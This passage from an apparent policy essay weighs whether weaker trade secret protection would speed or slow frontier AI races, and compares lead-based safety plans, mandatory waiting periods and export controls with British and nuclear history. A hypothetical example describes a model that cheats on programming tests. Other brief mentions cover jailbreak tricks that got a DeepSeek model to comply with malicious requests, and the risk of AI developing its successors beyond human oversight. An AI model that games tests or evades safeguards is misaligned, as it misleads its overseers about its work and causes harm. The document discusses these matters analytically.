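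The model assumes that copying costs the winner nothing, which is true only if the loser sells to different customers. If every dollar the loser gains comes from the winner, winning is worth only (1 − 2s)V more than losing. The middle case in the table, with s = 0.2 and k = 2, then gives 13.3 instead of 17.8, and the two effects cancel at 14% rather than 28%. The model also assumes that somebody always wins, however little the two spend, so it leaves out the danger that each developer waits for the other to pay for the research. It counts only spending as effort, although a developer can also get ahead by taking less care.

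### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between the teams.

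Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety q, the second team can just beat it by choosing q − Δ. That would give the second team a payoff of about q − Δ, while letting the leader win gives it q(1 − e). Undercutting therefore doesn't pay as long as q is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses

**safety = Δ/e**, or 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

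With a lead of 0.4 and the maximum enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 0.2, the chance is 80%.

Copying also reduces enmity, which weakens this argument for protecting leads. A team that can copy the winner and get a share s of its payoff has an enmity of 1 − s, so the leader's safety becomes Δ/(1 − s), where Δ is its lead. If weaker legal protection shortens the lead from 0.4 to 0.3 and gives the loser a quarter of the winner's payoff, safety stays at 0.4 (0.3/0.75). Copying makes the race more dangerous only if it shortens the lead by a larger percentage than the share of the payoff it gives the loser.

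The companies' behaviour is only weak evidence on whether competition makes them less careful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI waited 218 days after it finished training GPT-4 to release it. They estimate that Anthropic waited 114 days to release Fable 5, assuming that training of the underlying Mythos model ended in mid-February. Closer competition may have shortened the wait, but so may faster testing, and two models are too few to establish a trend.

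*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the link between position and care more directly. Pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Fear of falling behind and the opponent's choices, not just a taste for risk, helped to explain unsafe behaviour. This suggests that a follower may cut corners too, whereas in *Racing to the Precipice* only the winner's care matters. But the players were individuals in a simplified game, without a company's lawyers, customers or reputation.

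### Whether it helps to know how far rivals have got

*Racing to the Precipice* finds that more information about teams' capabilities can increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, maximum enmity and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capability, including its own. It rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both capabilities are public. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low, so a reckless team wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, even a very strong team cuts its precautions if it sees a rival close behind.

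If so, strong secrecy would make the race safer, and leaks would be dangerous even if nobody used them to catch up. Results from later models are more mixed. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) found that information can raise or lower the danger, because countries that learn they are far apart may compete less. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes a large difference to who wins.

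In *Racing to the Precipice*, each team makes a single choice, so none can respond to another's restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms keep developing until each decides to stop for good. Pushing the frontier forward creates the danger. Once the danger is high enough relative to the profits from going further, each firm wants to stop, provided the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other stops, neither develops beyond a definite point, but if they are slow to find out, both may race until disaster.

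However, faster detection can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first when both have some doubt about whether their rival is rational. In a second model, from *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can slow down and speed up again. Restraint is harder to sustain in this model if capabilities stay hidden until a product comes out, because a firm can then build a big lead before its rival reacts.

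These later models seem to fit frontier AI better, since the same few companies watch each other release a series of AI systems. They give reason to think that secrecy about progress is dangerous, but not secrecy about methods. A rival can learn that a developer has reached some capability without learning how to reproduce it, so a law could require developers to report what their unreleased systems can do and still protect their training methods.

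According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), a laboratory that publishes evidence of a dangerous capability can give its competitors a reason to hurry. More advanced projects produce such evidence more often, so the warning suggests that the laboratory has reached an important milestone. But competitors also learn from the warning that hurrying is riskier than they thought.

Whether countries race may also depend on how far behind the follower is. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a country that is behind and only moderately hostile holds back from using a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. Copying could let it catch up. But a leader can use its knowledge to prevent a race. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of being first are high, whether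 such a pact is possible depends on how far apart the two countries are.

### If every developer published at once

The newest model, from *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), quantifies a race between three AI companies. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Finishing early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but moving fast raises the risk of a catastrophe that would destroy all three companies' stakes.

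| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| timing matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| timing matters twice as much | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| two companies | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| four companies | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| every finding published at once | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

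The comparisons between rows are more useful than the probabilities themselves, which are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, then set the importance of timing so that the model would reproduce a racing share of 50%.

The strongest theoretical case that less protection could slow a race rests on a scenario in which all the companies publish every finding immediately. Nobody can then get ahead, because each company's research also moves the others forward. A company that speeds up adds to a danger it fully shares, so the companies slow to the pace they would have chosen together.

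Weaker trade secret law would fall far short of that ideal because it would leave three problems in place. Gan notes that delayed publication gives the publisher a head start again, and that private research restores the reason to speed up. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who would gain access to published findings.

The middle rows of the table show the likely effects of weaker protection, which partly offset each other. If copying made arrival dates matter half as much, research would fall from 50% of computing power to 8%. But if copying also allowed a fourth company to join, research would rise again. Gan's formula for the pressure on each company gives 8.3 for three companies, 5.8 for four when arrival dates matter half as much, and 10.6 for four when they matter as much as before. A fourth competitor would therefore undo only part of the reduction. The model fixes safety's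 share at 5%, so the result could change if companies were free to reduce it.

### Why investment keeps growing under short leads

A familiar political version of the prize effect is the argument that nobody will pay for the next frontier model if rivals can copy the current one within months and sell the copy cheaply. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported in July 2026 that Chinese open-weight models held the top five places on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers choose between hundreds of AI systems. A Mozilla executive said cheaper models could cost up to 50 times less for routine work. OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that, Axios wrote, depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative.

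So far investment has not matched this argument's prediction. Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November 2026, which Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, lists about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion a quarter, which was twelve times the rate a year earlier. Followers were catching up faster over this period. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that with each new generation, open models have taken half as long to match the first closed model.

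OpenAI and Anthropic have also sped up, together releasing a new model every 51 days on average since 2025, compared with every 120 days in the generation before. We would expect this from the closeness effect, but it doesn't prove the effect, because more computing power and AI-written code also make releases quicker.

A short lead can therefore still be profitable despite free-riding. If only a tenth of Anthropic's revenue depended on having a better model than its followers, five months of that revenue at the third-quarter rate would be worth about $2.8 billion. According to Moser, most industrial research laboratories in surveys have long rated secrecy and being first to market above patents. Moser also warns that strong rights for early inventors can discourage later ones, so more protection would not necessarily bring more investment.

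But the filing isn't a full answer to the argument. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, after a profit in the previous quarter, and its revenue growth slowed from about 144% to 47%. The company mainly blamed the loss on expensive short-term computing contracts. Nobody outside the company can tell how much of the slowdown came from cheaper rivals and how much from its size. The spending commitments also reflect what Anthropic expected when it signed them, which may turn out to be wrong.

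Customers and scale probably protect the leaders as well. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but they still use Fable for daily work, partly because they prefer the products Anthropic has built around it. A follower that copies a model's abilities doesn't get the leader's products, customers or data centres. OpenRouter's rankings may understate this advantage, since its users can switch models more easily than companies that have built their software around one supplier.

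Governments have reasons to race that do not depend on profit. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, quotes OpenAI warning American officials of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri argues that politicians give up safety rules for leads that disappear within months. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. Fear of falling behind helps explain why governments hesitate to regulate, but it explains less well why companies invest, since they have to repay their investors.

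Some developers may also accept low profits now because they expect the final lead to be decisive. If AI takes over AI research, a company a few months ahead might stay ahead permanently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which countries treat coming second as infinitely bad and drop their safeguards to go faster. No one can tell from revenue figures how many developers expect a decisive lead, because a company that did and one that only expected a growing market would both buy as many chips as they could.

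Weaker legal protection should lead a developer racing for ordinary profits to spend somewhat less, because rivals could copy more of its work. If a developer expects the race to end in a decisive lead, it doesn't think the loser will have time to copy anything, so weaker protection would hardly reduce the value of winning. It would still bring that developer's rivals closer.

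## What strategies that rely on a lead need from the law

A developer that is well ahead can stop to test its models and still be in front. For this reason, some people who worry about dangerous AI want careful developers to have longer leads. Their argument has four premises:

1. A careful developer, or a country with careful developers, gets ahead.
2. The lead is long enough for a pause.
3. The developer uses the time for safety.
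4. No rival uses the pause to overtake it.

Legal protection of know-how can lengthen a lead and make overtaking harder. It has no direct effect on how a developer uses the time.

### Who relies on a lead

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. In a close race, Anthropic expects companies to release models sooner and with less testing, and governments to hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind. It also thinks Chinese developers take less care over safety. Only three of the top 13 had published any safety evaluations. When CAISI used a common trick for getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

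The paper asks Congress to clarify that distillation attacks are illegal. In July, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months and said it could have been a year to 18 months without distillation (Seth 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of holding such beliefs with more confidence than the facts support.

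According to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September that AI companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead Chinese projects. In November he proposed a waiting period during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future ones. It would initially last perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a government agency could lengthen it. He wants to prevent AI systems from building their own successors without human understanding.

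In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he wants a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are workable and rivals adopt them to attract staff and customers. He denies that his strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI", but he concedes that it works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

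Some of Amodei's critics would rely on a lead too. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) sets out the position of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants to pause AI research and negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, the group would want the United States to develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China.

### How much of the lead a wait would use

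The best Chinese models are roughly four to eight months behind the best commercially available American models. A single 90-day wait would shorten that lead by at most three months, but the wait would apply again to each much stronger model. Lifland's group modelled a wait of 60 to 90 days that starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement. Its median estimates are a delay of about two months for AI that can fully automate AI research, and about 3.5 to 5 months for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The group stresses that both figures are very uncertain.

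The table shows how much of the lead would remain after one 90-day wait (3 months) or after the largest of these delays (5 months). A negative number means the follower has overtaken the leader.

| Lag today | Delay from waiting | Lead left under present law | Lead left if weaker law cuts the lag by 1 month | Lead left if it cuts the lag by 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 1 | 0 | −1 |
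| 4 months | 5 months | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| 6 months | 3 months | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 6 months | 5 months | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 8 months | 3 months | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 8 months | 5 months | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The present lead is long enough for a single wait, though only just if the lag is four months. It is long enough for repeated waits if the lag is six months or more. If weaker protection cut the lead by two months, the follower would overtake after a single wait if the lag is four months, and after repeated waits if it is six. Losing one month would leave the two sides level in those cases. With 60-day waits, the leader would be a month to a month and a half better off in each case.

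These figures may be too pessimistic. Chinese developers learn from American models, so they would probably slow down too if those models came later. Also, a lead begins when a company finishes a model, which can be weeks before the model goes on sale.

But the proposal could give rivals a head start if a company sold its new model during the waiting period. Anthropic says Chinese developers use American models as tools in their own AI research. A rival with a false account could use the new model for research up to 90 days before its maker was allowed to. A thief who copied the weights could do the same, without any limits on use. The wait would protect a lead better if the developer also kept the model off the market and secured the weights first.

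Weaker trade secret law probably wouldn't shorten the lag by as much as a month. In the earlier worked example, a follower would have to get the leader's know-how about 1.6 months sooner to shorten the lag by one month, and 3.2 months sooner to shorten it by two. Chhabra's figures imply that distillation has shortened the US lead by six to nine months. That seems too high. In the same example, distillation would have to cut the computing power Chinese developers need by a factor of four to nine to have that effect, and nobody has shown a saving that large for a frontier model.

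Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months also depends more on chips than on secrets. The company cites an estimate that tighter chip controls would give the United States about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. At that ratio, the lag in the example is nearly 14 months if the follower's know-how is six months old, and still 10 months if the follower knows everything the leader knows. Chhabra (2025) himself told senators that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

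Legal protection would matter more if the agency wanted a much longer wait. A six-month wait would use up a six-month lead, and if leaks shortened that lead, the country would have to shorten the wait by as much to avoid falling behind.

### Domestic and foreign rivals

A company that waits alone risks losing its place to another American company. Anthropic says it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to secure the weights and improve alignment (making the model's behaviour match what its developers intend). Amodei called the delay substantial because American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

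Anthropic has already weakened one promise for this reason. Its safety policy used to commit it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the third version, saying that the overall danger depends on several developers. It now recommends safety measures for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

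If the law makes every American developer wait before using a new model, none of them needs a lead over the others to be able to wait. Legal protection between American companies then hardly matters to the plan, but the rule must be worded carefully. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 March and must wait until 30 May, and company B finishes an equally good one on 1 May. If B must also wait 90 days, A keeps its two-month lead. If the rule covers only models that advance the frontier, B can start using its model at once, four weeks before A, because B's model only equals A's. Anthropic's voluntary version covers only its own models that advance the frontier, so a law would need a different test, such as a fixed level of capability.

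Chinese developers would not have to obey the rule. Fudan University's commentary notes that Anthropic argued in a June report that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a verified pause by laboratories in several countries. In his September plan, Amodei included coordination with authoritarian governments but also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*).

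A lead might help to bring China into an agreement. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because of the American lead, as Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. But Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Bauschard adds that Beijing could see a very large American lead as a sign that its time to act is running out, and cites a warning that it might then attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects.

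These views are compatible if a lead gets China to negotiate but the agreement has to let China catch up. The United States might then have to share some of the know-how it had been protecting. Protection would still have given it something to bargain with, but could not be permanent.

### Whether developers spend their leads on safety

A developer can also use a lead to get further ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race it warns about, and questions whether the industry should police itself. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that Anthropic races towards superintelligence so that it can also race to the top, and that this prompts other companies to run both races.

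Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for its mission. The six-week delay is an example, but in Lifland's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of the company's research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, not to use a frontier model for research on improving future ones during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland estimates that keeping this up would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is hopelessly inadequate. On his optimistic assumption that six more generations of Claude will follow, the waits would total 84 days.

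Anthropic has used some of its lead for safety work, though not much so far. Stronger trade secret law could give it more time but could not make it use that time for testing. A mandatory wait would at least stop a company from immediately using its best model to extend its lead, but it would not guarantee useful safety work in the meantime.

### Leads that last only months

Abiri argues against what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. It assumes that speed brings a lasting lead, that regulation slows innovation, and that the lead makes the country safer. He disputes the first assumption by citing a performance gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He disputes the second by arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and that companies say good governance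 streamlines their work. He disputes the third because he expects deregulation to help rivals and terrorists get the same dangerous tools, and eventually to lead countries to deploy systems they cannot control.

A percentage gap is a poor measure of how many months a lead lasts. Abiri also mainly criticizes a different plan from Amodei's, since Amodei wants to use a lead to allow more regulation. But a lead of a few months is a problem for both plans. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, hopes to gain "even an extra year or two" for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability. A lead of four to eight months is between a sixth and two thirds of that time. Lifland thinks the research needs many years, which would be longer than any lead the United States could plausibly keep.

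Other safety work takes less time. Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview in April, and Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. About five months later, according to the House committees, a Chinese model matched Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks. Firefox's developers had most of that time to repair their software before attackers could use an equally capable open model. A lead of months can therefore be very useful when defenders know what to fix, but it is much less useful for alignment, because researchers don't yet know what would work.

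If Abiri is right that good rules speed companies up, ordinary testing and reporting rules would use up less of the lead than their opponents fear. That argument doesn't apply to a waiting period, which is meant to take time.

### Secrecy and outside checks

Secrecy about methods can also hide danger from governments and the public. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) found "systemic opacity" in the industry. They wanted more disclosure about matters such as safety practices and testing before release, and protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluators.

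Toner told the Senate that intellectual property "must not be used as an excuse" for withholding information about risks. She wants companies to disclose their test results, the goals they train their models to pursue, and why they think their precautions are sufficient. She also wants them to report how far they have automated their own research, which a regulator would need to know to enforce a waiting period. Little of this overlaps with the architectures, training recipes and datasets that rivals want.

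Some of the disclosed information might still help a competitor. Toner answers that companies already hold this information on their own computers, where spies can try to steal it. A disclosure should be judged by how much it adds to that risk, and a report to a secure government office adds less than posting the information on a public website.

Weaker trade secret law would make some outside checks easier. A company would find it harder to resist a disclosure law by claiming a trade secret, as xAI is doing in California, and employees would face less legal risk for speaking out. The 2016 Act already protects people who confidentially report a suspected violation of law to the government. But Toner notes that whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, and a dangerous model may be legal.

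However, weaker law could make it harder for evaluators to work inside companies. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have access much like an employee's, so they can examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. A company has more reason to allow this if it can sue over leaks. Without trade secret law, a confidentiality agreement would still bind the evaluator, but the company would have little recourse against a rival that got the secret from the evaluator. A specific exception for safety information therefore seems better for oversight than weaker protection for everything.

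### Opening safety know-how while protecting the rest

Weaker protection would also let safety methods spread, but trade secret law is probably not the main obstacle. Developers can always share their own secrets, and Amodei's Race to the Top depends on rivals adopting the safety methods that companies publish. The law limits the spread only of what developers choose to keep secret, and they have good reason to keep some of it secret. For example, publishing the details of a filter for dangerous requests would help people evade it.

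Some developers also don't fully use the methods that are already public. Ways of training a model to refuse harmful requests have been published for years, yet DeepSeek's model complied with nearly all such requests in the American test. More sharing could help, since resisting tricks that get around this training may also take unpublished methods, but it won't make a developer spend time on safeguards if it doesn't want to.

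Governments can share safety know-how without weakening the law. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States and China jointly write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid AI progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. At their May summit, the two governments discussed best practices for keeping the most powerful models from non-state groups. A duty to publish certain safety methods could spread more know-how, since earlier publication of patent applications spread knowledge in the United States.

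Lawmakers would have difficulty with methods that improve both safety and capability. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make AI systems do what people want, and it became one of the main ways to make chatbots useful. Instructions for testing whether a model can carry out a cyberattack may also teach people how to make it carry one out.

Suppose a developer finds that its model cheats on programming tests, and changes how it rewards the model during training. The change reduces cheating from 20% of tasks to 2%, but also makes the model better at programming. The developer can tell the public how often the model cheats without revealing the method, and can show the new reward system to an evaluator who has promised confidentiality. But a rival whose model cheats needs the method itself, which would also improve its model's programming.

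Whether the developer should share the method depends on what the rival would do without it. If the rival is about to release an equally capable model that cheats, the safety gain probably outweighs the few weeks of work the rival would save. If the method would let the rival reach a dangerous capability much sooner, the case for keeping it secret is stronger. A statute could not settle this in advance for every method, so someone with access to the details would have to decide case by case.

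## Whether law can stop AI know-how from spreading between countries

Trade secret law lets a company sue someone who takes its know-how, but the company may choose not to sue, and it may sell or publish what it knows. Nonproliferation policy aims to keep a dangerous capability from spreading to more states or groups. A government pursuing this goal needs powers it can use regardless of what the owner wants, such as export controls, secrecy orders, sanctions and espionage law.

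### Commercial protection and denial by the state

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic also needed a licence to give any foreign person access, even one of its own employees. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from customers. It said officials were worried about reported ways of getting round the models' safeguards, but it considered these workarounds minor and common to other models. The department lifted the order after Anthropic added more safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

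The department most likely relied on a 2018 export control statute, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The statute lets officials tell a company privately that it needs a licence, a power they had often used for chips but never so broadly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog calls it odd that the order cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, such as China and Russia, yet restricted access for all foreigners.

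The order did not depend on whether the models were trade secrets or whether Anthropic could sue anyone for copying them. Congress could therefore abolish a company's right to sue and leave export controls as strong as before. But some changes would weaken both kinds of law. Economic espionage is a crime only if the stolen information is a trade secret, so narrowing the definition of a trade secret would reduce the number of thefts prosecutors could charge. Requiring companies to publish their know-how could also exempt it from export controls, because American export rules make an exception for software that is widely available.

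If a country declines to enforce either kind of law, its companies are free to use whatever know-how they can get, as Dutch and Swiss companies were when their countries had no patents. The United States can still stop people and goods at its own border and threaten foreign companies that need American customers, banks or chips.

### Britain's bans on emigration and machinery

Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home is the closest historical test of whether a state can stop know-how from spreading abroad. In the eighteenth century Parliament banned skilled workers from emigrating and banned exports of many machines and tools, first for textiles and metalwork and later for trades such as glass and paper. Jeremy (1977), in *Damming the Flood*, studied the records of the Board of Trade, which coordinated much of the effort, and concluded that the policy became increasingly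 contradictory and impossible to enforce. Parliament let skilled workers leave from 1824 and lifted the last controls on machinery exports in 1843.

Evading the bans was often easy. Samuel Slater, who had learned to use the new water-powered spinning frame as an apprentice in Derbyshire, told the authorities he was a farmer and sailed to New York at 21. By 1793 he was running a mill in New England. A cutler called Samuel Mearbeck left with his tools. When customs officers in Boston asked how he had managed it without swearing a false oath, he quoted Samuel Butler's line that whoever imposes an oath makes it, not the man who takes it for convenience.

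Smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery, according to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's article. British officials also had trouble identifying offenders abroad. One exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

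The bans may still have slowed Britain's rivals. English mills first used the water frame in 1769. It reached France by 1779 and the Netherlands by 1785, Duncan Weldon writes in Engelsberg Ideas' *ASML and the West's technology dilemma*. The bans therefore delayed it by at most ten years in France and sixteen in the Netherlands. Some of that delay would have happened anyway, because foreign manufacturers had to hear about the machine, raise money and train workers. Weldon says the consensus among economic historians is that the bans made copying more expensive and materially delayed it.

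A ten-year delay mattered to Britain because the water frame was useful for decades. An AI training method may be out of date within a year, so a ban that delayed its spread by only six months could cover half its useful life. But files cross borders much faster than spinning frames did.

### Having the instructions and being able to use them

Many countries made little use of British methods even when nobody was hiding them. Engineers had published detailed manuals, such as an 1851 guide for cotton spinners that covered everything from the size of the building to the upkeep of each machine. Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein (2025), in *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution*, searched library catalogues in 33 languages. They found that 84% of technical books in 1870 were in English, French, German or Italian, while only 71 books were in Arabic.

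Japanese had no words for much of the new technology, so Japan's government produced a large technical dictionary and paid for translations. By 1890 only English and French had more technical books than Japanese did. Between 1883 and 1896, manufacturing's share of Japanese exports tripled to about 60%.

To test whether the books helped, Juhász and colleagues measured how closely the wording of each industry's manuals matched the wording of British patents. Textiles scored high and charcoal low. In Japanese industries that scored one standard deviation higher, exports grew 12 percentage points a year faster and productivity grew 1.2 points faster. This pattern appeared in Japan only after the wave of translation, and elsewhere only in regions that spoke one of the four European languages.

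The study gives good evidence that written knowledge helped, although only one country made such a sudden change. Japan's low wages could have favoured textiles even without the books, but its wages were already low before the translations, and other poor regions of Asia did not show the same pattern. The British knowledge was already public, so Japan's own effort to learn it made the difference.

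Nuclear weapons were harder to copy, because even detailed plans were not enough. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) includes a study, written with Graham Spinardi, of how much bomb design depends on tacit knowledge. Physics Today quotes their definition of the opposite, explicit knowledge, as information that people can put into words or symbols, and so store and copy in documents or files. The table gives their dates for the first five countries to build an atomic bomb.

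| Country | Start of development | First test | Years | Help with the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | none |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | a detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | over 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | none known |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | about 9 | some data in shredded Soviet papers |

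Other countries found the atomic bomb hard to build even after the United States had built one. The Soviet Union took slightly longer to copy the American bomb than the Americans had taken to invent it. The project's leader asked for 70 people, and although an official questioned why he needed so many, he eventually needed many times more. The British could not stop their explosive charges from shrinking unevenly in the moulds, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Pakistan reportedly received a proven Chinese design but still needed several years to master part of it.

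These dates don't measure how hard the design was, because each country also had to produce plutonium or enriched uranium, and some spent more money or felt more urgency than others. American designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that a newcomer needed five years to become useful, but some were arguing against a ban on nuclear tests, which gave them a reason to stress experience. Tacit knowledge also seems to matter most for a country's first bomb. Three of the four countries that built hydrogen bombs after the United States moved from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb faster than the Americans had.

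### Which of these cases AI resembles

A thief with suitable chips can run stolen model weights without knowing how to build the model. Training code and algorithmic secrets are useful to people who already know the field. China's leading developers know it very well and could probably use a leaked method within weeks or months.

A country without an AI industry is more like Japan in 1870. It could download an open-weight model and use it the same day, but it could not soon build its own frontier model from a leaked training method, because it would first need engineers who had trained large models.

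Like bomb designers, researchers who train models have tacit knowledge, but they can build it up faster. If they have chips, they can try a new method on a small model within days, whereas nuclear tests were rare, expensive and hard to measure.

Machines can also replace some tacit knowledge. MacKenzie notes that later nuclear bomb programmes could buy computers and instruments that the early ones had to build themselves or do without. AI models that write training code and run experiments may similarly replace some of the tacit knowledge in AI research. A country trying to catch up could then manage with fewer experienced researchers, so a leading country would protect less of its know-how by keeping its own researchers at home.

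### Whether know-how is the bottleneck

The argument for stopping AI know-how from spreading between countries holds only if know-how is the main thing rivals lack and governments can keep it from them. The benefits of the delay must also outweigh its drawbacks, and withholding know-how must not provoke rivals into speeding up their own work.

Know-how is probably not China's main bottleneck. In the earlier worked example, a follower with a fifth of the leader's computing power was still 6.7 months behind even when it knew everything the leader knew. But for someone who only wants to use a frontier model, the bottleneck is the weights, which are know-how that a thief can copy in full.

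Chips are also easier to control than know-how. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and under American pressure the Dutch government has gradually restricted what ASML may sell to China. These machines contain thousands of parts, some of them advanced products from other countries, so they are harder to copy than a spinning machine, which an experienced mechanic like Slater could rebuild.

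The biggest difference between know-how and chips is that know-how needs to escape only once. Suppose ten smugglers each try to take 1,000 chips abroad, and the authorities have a 90% chance of stopping each one. On average, 1,000 of the 10,000 chips get through. If ten people try to take the same secret abroad at the same odds, there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds and a rival country gets the whole secret.

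Chip controls don't fully work either. Lambert writes in Interconnects that he has heard Chinese developers get a meaningful amount of computing power for training by evading them. According to Weldon, China has begun making a less advanced kind of chip-printing machine, based heavily on Dutch technology, though its industry may be a decade behind ASML.

The two kinds of control also strengthen each other. In the worked example, outdated know-how delays a follower more if chip controls stop its computing power from growing. Protecting know-how would therefore be more useful to a government that also enforced strict chip controls.

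### Whether governments can deny it

During the Cold War the United States and its allies limited exports to the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee with 17 members and no treaty. Only the United States controlled what buyers did with the goods afterwards. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* judges that the system worked for practical purposes, despite complaints at the time that it did not. Weldon cites good evidence that the controls were one of many things that held back productivity in the Soviet bloc.

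CoCom is better evidence for controlling goods such as computers than for controlling ideas. But the United States also regulated the spread of scientific and technical knowledge. Phenomenal World (2023), discussing a history by Mario Daniels and John Krige, describes the aim as a time lead over the Soviet Union. Governments are more likely to achieve that than to keep the knowledge secret forever.

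Export controls on software did worse. The United States banned exports of strong encryption until 1999, and foreign companies had begun to displace American ones by the time it gave up, according to CSIS's *The End of Export Controls*. CEPA, another think tank, says foreign makers of satellites and encryption advertised their products as free of American restrictions. It argues that the United States has much less power to block access to technology than it once had, after thirty years of technology spreading around the world.

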